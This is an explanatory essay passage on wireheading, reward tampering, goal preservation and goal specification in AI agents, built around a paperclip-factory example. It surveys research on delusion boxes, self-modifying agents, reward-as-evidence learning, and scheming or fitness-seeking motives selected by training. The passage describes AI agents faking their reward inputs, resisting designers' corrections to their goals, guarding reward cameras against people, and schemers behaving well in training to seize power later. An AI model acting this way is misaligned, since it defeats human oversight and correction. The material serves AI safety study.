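- The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a particular goal once, as soon as possible.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many as it can of the environments that might be the real one.

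The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward it would earn by behaving honestly in a world that has one. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box is real and, at worst, nothing if it isn't:

value of using the box ≥ P × 1

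If it behaves honestly, it gets r per step if there is a box and, at best, 1 if there isn't:

value of honesty ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent is sure to use the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of honesty. That happens when P > Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to:

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to 91 per cent, because the agent has less to gain. Passing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since the calculation assumes the worst about the box and the best about honest work. If honest work earned the same average reward whether or not the box existed, the agent would use the box whenever its probability of existing exceeded that reward, which lowers the thresholds to 50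 and 90 per cent.

In his master's thesis, *AIXIJS*, John Aslanides (2016) placed a simplified version of AIXI in a grid with a reward dispenser and a tile that would make all the agent's future inputs maximally rewarding. The agent could plan six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally, with no hint of what it would do later, until the tile came within range. Then it headed straight for the tile and ignored everything else.

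The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. Ring and Orseau define its utility only in terms of its observations, so it succeeds once it observes the right things, even if the box produced them. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the box could show the agent the right observations in three steps, while the real task would take ten. The agent is then sure to use the box if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists, since 2³ ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1/128. Here the agent does choose the easier option because it is easier, but only because Ring and Orseau made it value earlier success more.

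The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce something perfectly predictable, such as an endless string of zeros. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It cannot learn which of the many possible worlds with a box it lives in by watching observations it made up, so it keeps exploring. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for a general AI. This is an odd recommendation from a safety standpoint, since an agent that wants only to learn might harm people to do so.

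Ring and Orseau's result is sometimes taken as support for the Lebowski theorem, but the three agents that use the box all have signal goals. The goal-seeking agent would have behaved differently if its utility had depended on events outside the box. Using the box would not necessarily make the other two idle. Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement-learning agent with a box could come to act as if its only aim were to survive.

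### Agents that can change their own goals

The delusion box changes what an agent sees but not its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can replace their utility functions at any step. One example is a chess program that earns reward for winning and sends its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether the program would send the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and whether it predicts that a new utility function would change its later behaviour.

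Suppose the factory AI scores each day between 0 and 1, a normal day's production scores 0.8, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Carrying on forever is then worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. Now suppose that during the first day the AI rewrites its utility function so that everything scores 1, and that it still finishes that day's clips but does nothing afterwards.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Carry on | Rewrite | Choice |
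|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 8 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, expecting to behave as before | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting its new goal to change its behaviour | 8 | 0.8 | Carry on |

Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. Hedonistic agents get the highest possible value by rewriting their goals. Ignorant agents are indifferent to changing themselves, so they may damage themselves by accident. A realistic agent may alter itself, for example to run faster, but every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. Goal preservation therefore requires an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. Omohundro assumed both conditions when he argued for goal preservation.

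Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules, once gave itself an easier goal and stopped working. Lenat would leave it running overnight, and Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes his account of finding it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had altered its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and had then found that it could avoid errors by doing nothing. But it apparently discovered only after adopting the new rule that doing nothing would satisfy it. That makes it more like an agent that doesn't know what changing its goal will lead to than a superintelligence that deliberately chooses an easier goal.

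Lenat solved the problem by moving the code that evaluated success to a place where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but not for a superintelligence, which could break through the barrier or persuade someone else to. He considers wireheading an unsolved problem in sufficiently capable self-improving machines, despite the common opinion that they would choose not to wirehead.

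The theorem about realistic agents is only partly reassuring, because it covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its input. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. The same reasoning that kept a paperclip maximiser from wireheading would lead it to fight anyone who tried to change its goal.

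### Goals about the modelled world

An agent can resist false input only if its goal depends on more than that input. No agent has direct access to the world, so the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed basing utility on the agent's model of the world, which it infers from everything it has seen and done. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he illustrated this with his dogs. He wants them to be well, and he judges this by what he believes about them, not just by what he can see at the moment, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. Watching a film doesn't confuse him, because it updates his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

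The factory AI could work the same way. If it knew it had attached a recording to its sensor, its model would contain one recording and no new paperclips, so its utility would not rise. It might still experiment with the sensor to find out how the sensor worked.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gave a similar explanation of why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he values both now. He accepted that an agent that reasons this way needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

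Hibbard's proposal also does not require giving the machine a very unusual goal. He pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box only because of its specialised values, and that people will want AI systems for many other purposes.

A companion paper by Everitt and Hutter, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), supports Hibbard in one respect. An agent whose utility depends only on the true state of the world has no incentive to deceive itself, whereas an agent that values reward has a strong one. But some agents have to learn from evidence what they should value, and such an agent might shift the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. If the factory AI learned its goal from its owners' comments, it could try to get them to say that a thousand clips would be enough.

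### Tampering with the reward function and its inputs

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later returned to these problems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used causal influence diagrams, which chart an agent's decisions, its rewards and everything that connects them, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward, though such a path does not prove that the agent has that goal.

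If a standard reinforcement learner can reach its own reward function, its decisions can change that function and, through it, the reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and two tiles let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. The standard learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

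One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has at that moment, not the one it would have later. A standard agent deciding at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force then. The modified agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so it gains nothing by changing its reward function to make future rewards easier to get.

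One version of this agent correctly predicts that a different reward function would make it act differently later. In the grid, it avoids the user and the tiles so that nothing can change its mistaken reward function, and it collects rocks. The other version plans as if it would always follow its present reward function, even though it won't. It therefore expects no harm from a correction, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as the designers intended.

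These results depend on conditions that a real system might not meet. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent that protects its reward function must also learn nothing about the world from changes to that function. Otherwise, it might change the function to see how the user reacts.

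Current-reward-function optimisation does not stop an agent from faking the input to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation which makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. It has some reason not to if it needs the same camera to find its way around. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent has a stronger incentive to cheat, because it can cover that camera and still navigate.

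Hibbard's approach to this problem is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that has covered its camera lens still needs to predict what it would see if it cleared the lens again, so its beliefs should keep track of the real diamonds. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might record a 90 per cent chance that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old code would then reward the opposite behaviour. It is therefore hard for an agent that keeps learning to judge the future by its present goal, because the way it represents that goal may change.

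Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, designers could combine these methods so that an agent has no instrumental goal of tampering with its reward. This refutes the Lebowski theorem as a universal law, because an agent could be arbitrarily capable without having an incentive to hack its reward. It doesn't show that developers will build such agents or that the agents would be safe. An agent with a tamper-proof goal of making paperclips would be the paperclip maximiser Bostrom described.

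### The timing problem

The reply to Bach assumes that a rational agent has a reason to keep its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Arguments for instrumental convergence use only means-rationality, because they are meant to apply to any final goal, however pointless.

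Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She hasn't acted against her goal, because she no longer has it, and she didn't turn down any cake while she still had it. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, so means-rationality doesn't rule out the change.

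An obvious objection is that Ronya went wrong on Monday, when she could foresee what would happen. A critic on LessWrong makes this point with a similar example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. While she still wants the wall blue, she knows it will stay unpainted if she doesn't press the button, so pressing it is as necessary to her goal as buying the paint.

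Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up something now that one will need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. By the time Marian doesn't paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at anything she is trying to do.

The critic has the stronger argument if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, because that goal concerns the wall on the second day, whatever she wants by then. If her goal is only to act on whatever aims she has at the time, she can drop the aim of a blue wall without loss. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, another commenter expressed the difference as two sums. An agent that adds up how well each future moment satisfies its present values will protect those values. An agent that adds up how well each moment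 satisfies the values it will have at that moment should immediately give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. The second agent is much like the hedonistic agent in the table above.

A paperclip maximiser is by definition the first sort of agent, since its utility function ranks whole futures by how many clips they contain. It would therefore rank dropping its goal below keeping it if dropping it would lead to fewer clips. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the broader claim that any rational agent, however alien, would protect its final goals. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that preserve themselves, but denies that this follows from instrumental rationality alone.

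The timing problem isn't enough to establish Bach's Lebowski theorem either. Southan stresses that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will change their goals, and argues only that they would not be irrational if they did. The theorem requires an agent to have a reason to swap its goal for an easier one, and having no reason to keep a goal doesn't supply that.

### The experience machine

Humans are the only highly intelligent agents we can ask about this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. Yampolskiy calls this one of the best attempts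 to refute ethical hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

The machine is a delusion box for people. Someone who refuses to use it because they would leave their children behind is judging the offer by what they care about now, so it doesn't help to tell them that inside the machine they would believe their children were with them. Their refusal fits Hibbard's account of his dogs and is hard to reconcile with the idea that every intelligent creature wants only an internal signal.

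But people's answers depend on how the question is put. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. About half chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, and a large majority chose to stay when he said they would wake up in prison. If everyone cared above all about living in the real world, far more should have wanted to leave. Some of the reluctance to plug in is probably just a preference for the life one already has.

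What people do is also stronger evidence than what they say about an imaginary machine, and some people take drugs that destroy everything else they value. Yampolskiy gives other examples of people going straight for the reward, such as students who hack into school computers to change their grades and criminals who print their own money. These examples are less like wireheading than they seem. A counterfeiter usually wants money for what it can buy, so he fakes the signal that shopkeepers rely on.

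## What a written goal or a training reward makes a system pursue

Whether the factory AI would fake its count depends on whether it is aiming at paperclips or at the number on its counter. Its builders want paperclips, but they have to write a goal into the machine or train it with rewards, and either method can leave it pursuing something else.

### Tying a word to the world

Suppose the builders write the goal down. To the planning software, "paperclips" is a string of ten characters, and nothing about those characters connects them to bits of bent wire. They could add a definition, such as "bent wire that holds sheets of paper together", but "wire" and "paper" are only strings too.

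Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this predicament to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could look up a word, then every word in its definition, and continue forever without finding out what any of them meant. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. A program that only manipulates symbols has neither advantage, so its symbols mean something to the people who use it but not to the program.

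Harnad's solution was to tie the most basic symbols to the senses. A system would learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with a horse, and "horse" would be its name for whatever had those features. It could then combine concepts to form new ones, such as a zebra as a horse with stripes. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features. He was criticising symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, his criticism is therefore narrower than John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which also targets neural networks.

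A detector would give the factory AI's goal some content, but not necessarily the right content. If the AI's utility function counts how often the detector fires, the AI has a signal goal. To have a world goal, the AI needs a model of the world in which paperclips cause the detector to fire, and a utility function that counts the paperclips in that model. Somebody therefore has to find the part of the model that represents paperclips, and that part has to keep representing them as the AI learns.

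### When the model changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what happens when it doesn't. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model treats as existing. Suppose that an agent knows only classical physics, and that its programmers have told it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything.

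De Blanc proposed translating the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc wrote a program to look for the mapping between the two corridors that made their predictions most similar, about both where each move would lead and what the agent would see. The best mapping it found matched each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent can value each new square by averaging the utilities of the old squares it maps to, so it still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

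That is the goal most people would expect it to have, but the corridor is a very easy case. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said the calculation would be impractical for large models.

De Blanc also noted that an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs never has this problem, because changing its model does not change which inputs it could receive. A counter reading of a billion is the same reading in classical and quantum physics. He disliked such goals, since people who build a machine care about what it does to the world. But his observation supports those who expect the factory AI to tamper with its counter, because a goal about the counter's reading survives changes in what the machine believes. Such a goal is also easier to specify than one about the world.

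Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the difficulty as a challenge to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designer doesn't need to capture any human values or worry about the agent running slowly.

A companion entry, *ontology identification*, describes several attempts. One starts with AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every program able to predict its inputs. Those programs can represent the world in any way, so there is no general method for looking inside one and counting the diamonds. Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds would only give it a signal goal.

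The designers might instead allow only models made of atoms. Suppose they know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so they treat atoms as indivisible and have the agent count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments reveal the nucleus, the agent cannot represent it. Its best remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where an enormous computer is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in that outer universe, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

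A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but nobody had a formula for reaching that conclusion when the entry was written. Some of the choices also depend partly on values. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent would have to decide whether diamonds made of it count. The entry compares this with asking whether chimpanzees are enough like people for us to care about them in the same way. Knowing more about their brains helps, but we still have to decide which parts of a person matter to us. A real system would probably meet this problem long before it discovered any new physics, because its way of representing ordinary things would change as it learned.

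### Clips that only fit the definition

Bach's joke suggests that a machine would either turn the world into real paperclips or fake its score and stop. A badly specified goal about the world could lead to a third outcome, in which the machine transforms the world to produce easily made things that fit the goal's definition of a paperclip but are useless to everyone.

The goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open what counts as a paperclip. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether the term includes staples, clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them, clips in a computer simulation, or clips 20 nanometres long, which are far too small to hold paper. He adds that if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser becomes much less threatening, since it would have to leave some paper and some people to clip it.

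The answers greatly affect how many clips a gram of steel can make. An ordinary clip is about 3 centimetres long and weighs about a gram. Shrinking it to 20 nanometres divides each dimension by 1.5 million, so a gram of steel would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ clips. The 10²⁰ clips that made a bid for the world's resources worthwhile would take about 30 grams.

But the machine would not stop at 30 grams, because it could make about 2 × 10⁴⁶ of these clips from a mass of steel equal to the Earth's.

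A learned definition can have the same flaw. In Yudkowsky's version of the story about tiny smiling faces, a neural network learns to recognise happiness from a million pictures of people. If none of the pictures shows a microscopic face, they don't determine whether such a face counts as happy. If the tiny faces were ruled out, a machine that maximises the network's output would just make as many as it could of whatever was next easiest to make and still counted.

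### Could a superintelligence be so literal?

Many people object that no superintelligence could be as stupid as the ones in these stories. Hibbard made this objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. He thought the smiling-faces story required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further and argued that such a machine would contradict itself. The nanny is an AI whose goal is to make humans happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore imagines its programmers pointing out that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is an example. The story works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. Yet any superintelligence, he argues, would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its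 probabilities may be mistaken and that it has to cut its searches short. The nanny would have to know that it is fallible and still treat its conclusions as beyond question, an attitude Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to balance many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, denies that the story depends on any such doctrine. The nanny would listen to the protest, understand it fully, and know that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but they hadn't built it to share their wishes.

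This reply is right about a machine with a fixed utility function. The nanny can be wrong about whether the drip will work or what its programmers meant by "happy", and the programmers can correct it on both points. But if its goal is to maximise a certain pattern of brain activity, that goal can't be false, because it isn't a belief.

Designers could add code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found it odd that a machine required to ask the programmers first would begin by rewiring them. He is right if asking is a rule the machine must follow before it acts, but if the programmers' approval is just another quantity to maximise, the machine might still do best by rewiring them.

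The builders have to give the machine a goal before it is clever enough to work out what everyone meant. A superintelligence would eventually work this out, but its understanding would improve the goal only if the goal already required the machine to use that understanding.

Loosemore's objection is stronger when applied to a system that takes instructions in English and interprets them using everything it knows, as language models do. Such a system would be incompetent if it read "make people happy" as an order for dopamine drips, and the programmers' protest would be good evidence of what the instruction meant. But the system must already aim to follow instructions as people intend them, and its training has to produce that aim.

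Petersen tries to show that a superintelligence with a complicated goal might end up caring as well as understanding. Nobody can write out such a goal in full, so the machine has to learn some of it. But learning seems to require a standard, and any further standard the machine uses to correct its goal looks like its real goal. Petersen suggests the standard could be coherence, how well all the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself, but it would still guide the machine as it filled in the details.

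Petersen then argues that a coherent agent treats its later versions as continuing its own project, so it should see itself as continuing the project of the people who built it. It could work out why they wanted paperclips, and would make useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its builders' aims and everyone else's, so it would have to make sense of them all together. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

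The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from later versions back to the builders. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect how many clips there are. Its builders' wishes are in the past, and it could make its aims perfectly coherent by ignoring them. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as maximising the number of clips of a given alloy, shape and size. If a goal like that is enough for a superintelligence, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

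### The magic box

Instead of writing a definition, the factory's owners can send the AI a high number whenever they like what it has done and leave it to work out what pleased them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent might get this wrong, and that nothing it observed could show it the mistake.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box's screen, and a program reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent wants as much reward as possible and has to learn what brings it. It could hypothesise that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is the number the camera sees. The camera has only ever seen the box, so both hypotheses fit every observation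 so far, and more observations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

The agent could test the two hypotheses by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it between the box and the camera. If the first hypothesis is true, the paper will make no difference. If the second is true, the reward will be 1. The reward is in fact 1, because it comes through the camera, so the experiment refutes the first hypothesis, which is the one the designers were hoping for.

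The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. By trying the paper for one step, the agent loses at most 0.6 in reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, it gains 0.4 on every step from then on, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 4.

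Cohen and colleagues state the assumptions behind their argument, which are roughly these:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain from an experiment.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis about the box over the one about the camera.
- The experiment costs little under either hypothesis.
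- An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent would put the paper in front of the camera. The last two concern what happens when people try to take the paper away, since Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to guard the camera.

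The third assumption is the most doubtful. A designer might be able to build in a preference for explanations that refer to the state of the world, although de Blanc's crises and the diamond problem suggest that this would be difficult. The argument also depends on the agent choosing its actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. AIXI does this, but a system that has merely been trained with rewards may not.

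### Reward as evidence

Hutter and Tom Everitt had already proposed a way round this problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent would treat reward as evidence about its goal and not as the goal itself. It would start with a list of possible utility functions, give each a probability and update the probabilities as rewards arrived.

Such an agent might still fake the evidence, as one of their chess examples shows. Suppose the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can also set its reward sensor to any value. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to +1, only the second possibility will fit the evidence. It will then be certain that losing is worth +1, so it prefers this plan to a neutral position.

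Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a restriction on the agent's actions. The agent predicts its next reward in two ways, first from everything it knows about its sensor and then from its beliefs about the goal alone. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree. After an honest loss, both give a 2/3 chance of −1 and a 1/3 chance of +1. If the agent has rigged the sensor, the first prediction is +1 for certain while the second is unchanged, so the restriction rules the action out. The agent then has to judge losing by its present beliefs:

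value of losing = 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing.

The agent can still learn under this restriction. Seeing milk in the fridge should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Rigging the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent restricted in this way gains nothing by faking its reward. They also compared it with an ordinary reinforcement learner in a simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward signal. The ordinary learner always chose a state where it observed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an undistorted signal.

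The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Designers must also supply the list of possible goals, and some of these, such as "the sensor should read +1", could themselves favour deception. The magic box therefore remains a problem unless designers can keep such goals off the list or make the agent consider them very unlikely.

### What reward does in training

The agents described so far choose actions by calculating which will bring the most reward or utility. Developers don't normally build that calculation into a language model. They first train the model to predict text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring actions more likely.

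Alex Turner, who led the work on the first power-seeking theorems, argued from this that training with reward does not necessarily produce a system that wants reward, as people had assumed it would. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he described reward as changing an agent's habits of thought. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens those patterns of thought. The robot might later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened any tendency to pursue it, so it is unclear why the robot would try to seize it.

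Turner argued against a fairly strong claim. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably makes choices such as getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eating the pizza and getting no reward. A system can earn a lot of reward in training without resembling such an agent.

He partly acknowledged the limits of his argument in a 2023 note, which said that it concerned model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust behaviour directly and don't have the agent plan with a model of its environment. A program that plans by predicting reward does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. Some early readers accepted only the weaker claim that training with reward does not *necessarily* produce a system that tries to maximise it.

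A language model also differs from the robot because it may have read a great deal about reward, graders and test suites before reinforcement learning starts. If thinking about how the grader works helps the model score higher, training will strengthen that way of thinking too. Turner's argument is a reason not to presume that a trained system pursues reward, but training could still produce one that does.

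### Which motives would training select?

The behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a way to compare the possibilities. In this model, a motive is "fit" if the behaviour it produces in training helps it keep influencing the AI's behaviour after deployment. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises the model's three main families of very fit motives.

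Fitness-seekers want to influence the deployed AI's behaviour, or want something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as a high reward. Schemers want something this influence would help them get, such as long-term power, so they behave well in training. Kludges, the third family, are mixtures of more ordinary drives that together happen to produce the right behaviour.

In the paperclip factory, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would get almost identical scores for different reasons. The fitness-seeker would run the machines well to get a good score. The schemer might do so because it wants to turn the planet into paperclips later, and the original paperclip maximiser would be such a schemer if it understood that it was in training. The kludge might do so because it likes full crates and smooth-running machines and dislikes alarms.

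Redwood Research takes fitness-seekers seriously partly because, like schemers, they have a single goal that applies in every situation, and training may favour such simplicity. But a schemer also has to keep in mind that good behaviour is only a means to its real goal, and be ready to misbehave when that would work better. The system never uses this extra reasoning during training, so the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a guess about how learning works, and Redwood says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

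A reward-seeker, a system whose aim is to score well, is one kind of fitness-seeker, and there are others. In the simplest case it wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another system might care only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now. In basic policy-gradient training, this depends on the action's return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

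Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount rate. If the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, every action in effect shares it, and the two systems behave alike. They can behave differently if developers score each action separately. A system that pursues only the reward for its current action might be safer, because it would be almost impossible to take over the world in one action.

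A third kind of system pursues influence in deployment and would give up reward to get it. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what the post calls an honest test. They would truthfully offer the AI full control of its training inside an isolated computer and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should accept, even though its developers might then decide not to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should refuse and keep behaving well.

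The reward-seeker is the closest to the machine in Bach's joke, and the test would expose it while it was still fairly weak. Redwood Research worries that developers might then keep training until the AI passes. That could produce a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or an influence-seeker or a schemer, which would be harder to detect. The post reports signs of motives like reward-seeking in some current models, but real systems will probably have mixed motives. It is also unclear what any of these goals would mean to an AI in a situation very unlike training.

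### A wrong goal, or no steady goal?

All of these possibilities, except perhaps some kludges, involve a system that pursues something consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models' failures show this consistency. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 suggestion that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

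They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

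For example, suppose a model writes a piece of code ten times, and nine versions pass a test. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the total error is 0.1, so error-incoherence is 0.9. If only one version passes, the variance is still 0.09 but the total error is 0.9, so error-incoherence falls to 0.1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real programming problems and questions about safety. Across them, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder problems take longer. But when the researchers compared the shorter half of attempts at the same problem with the longer half, the longer attempts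 were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than how to keep heading towards it.

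Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is less useful to an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

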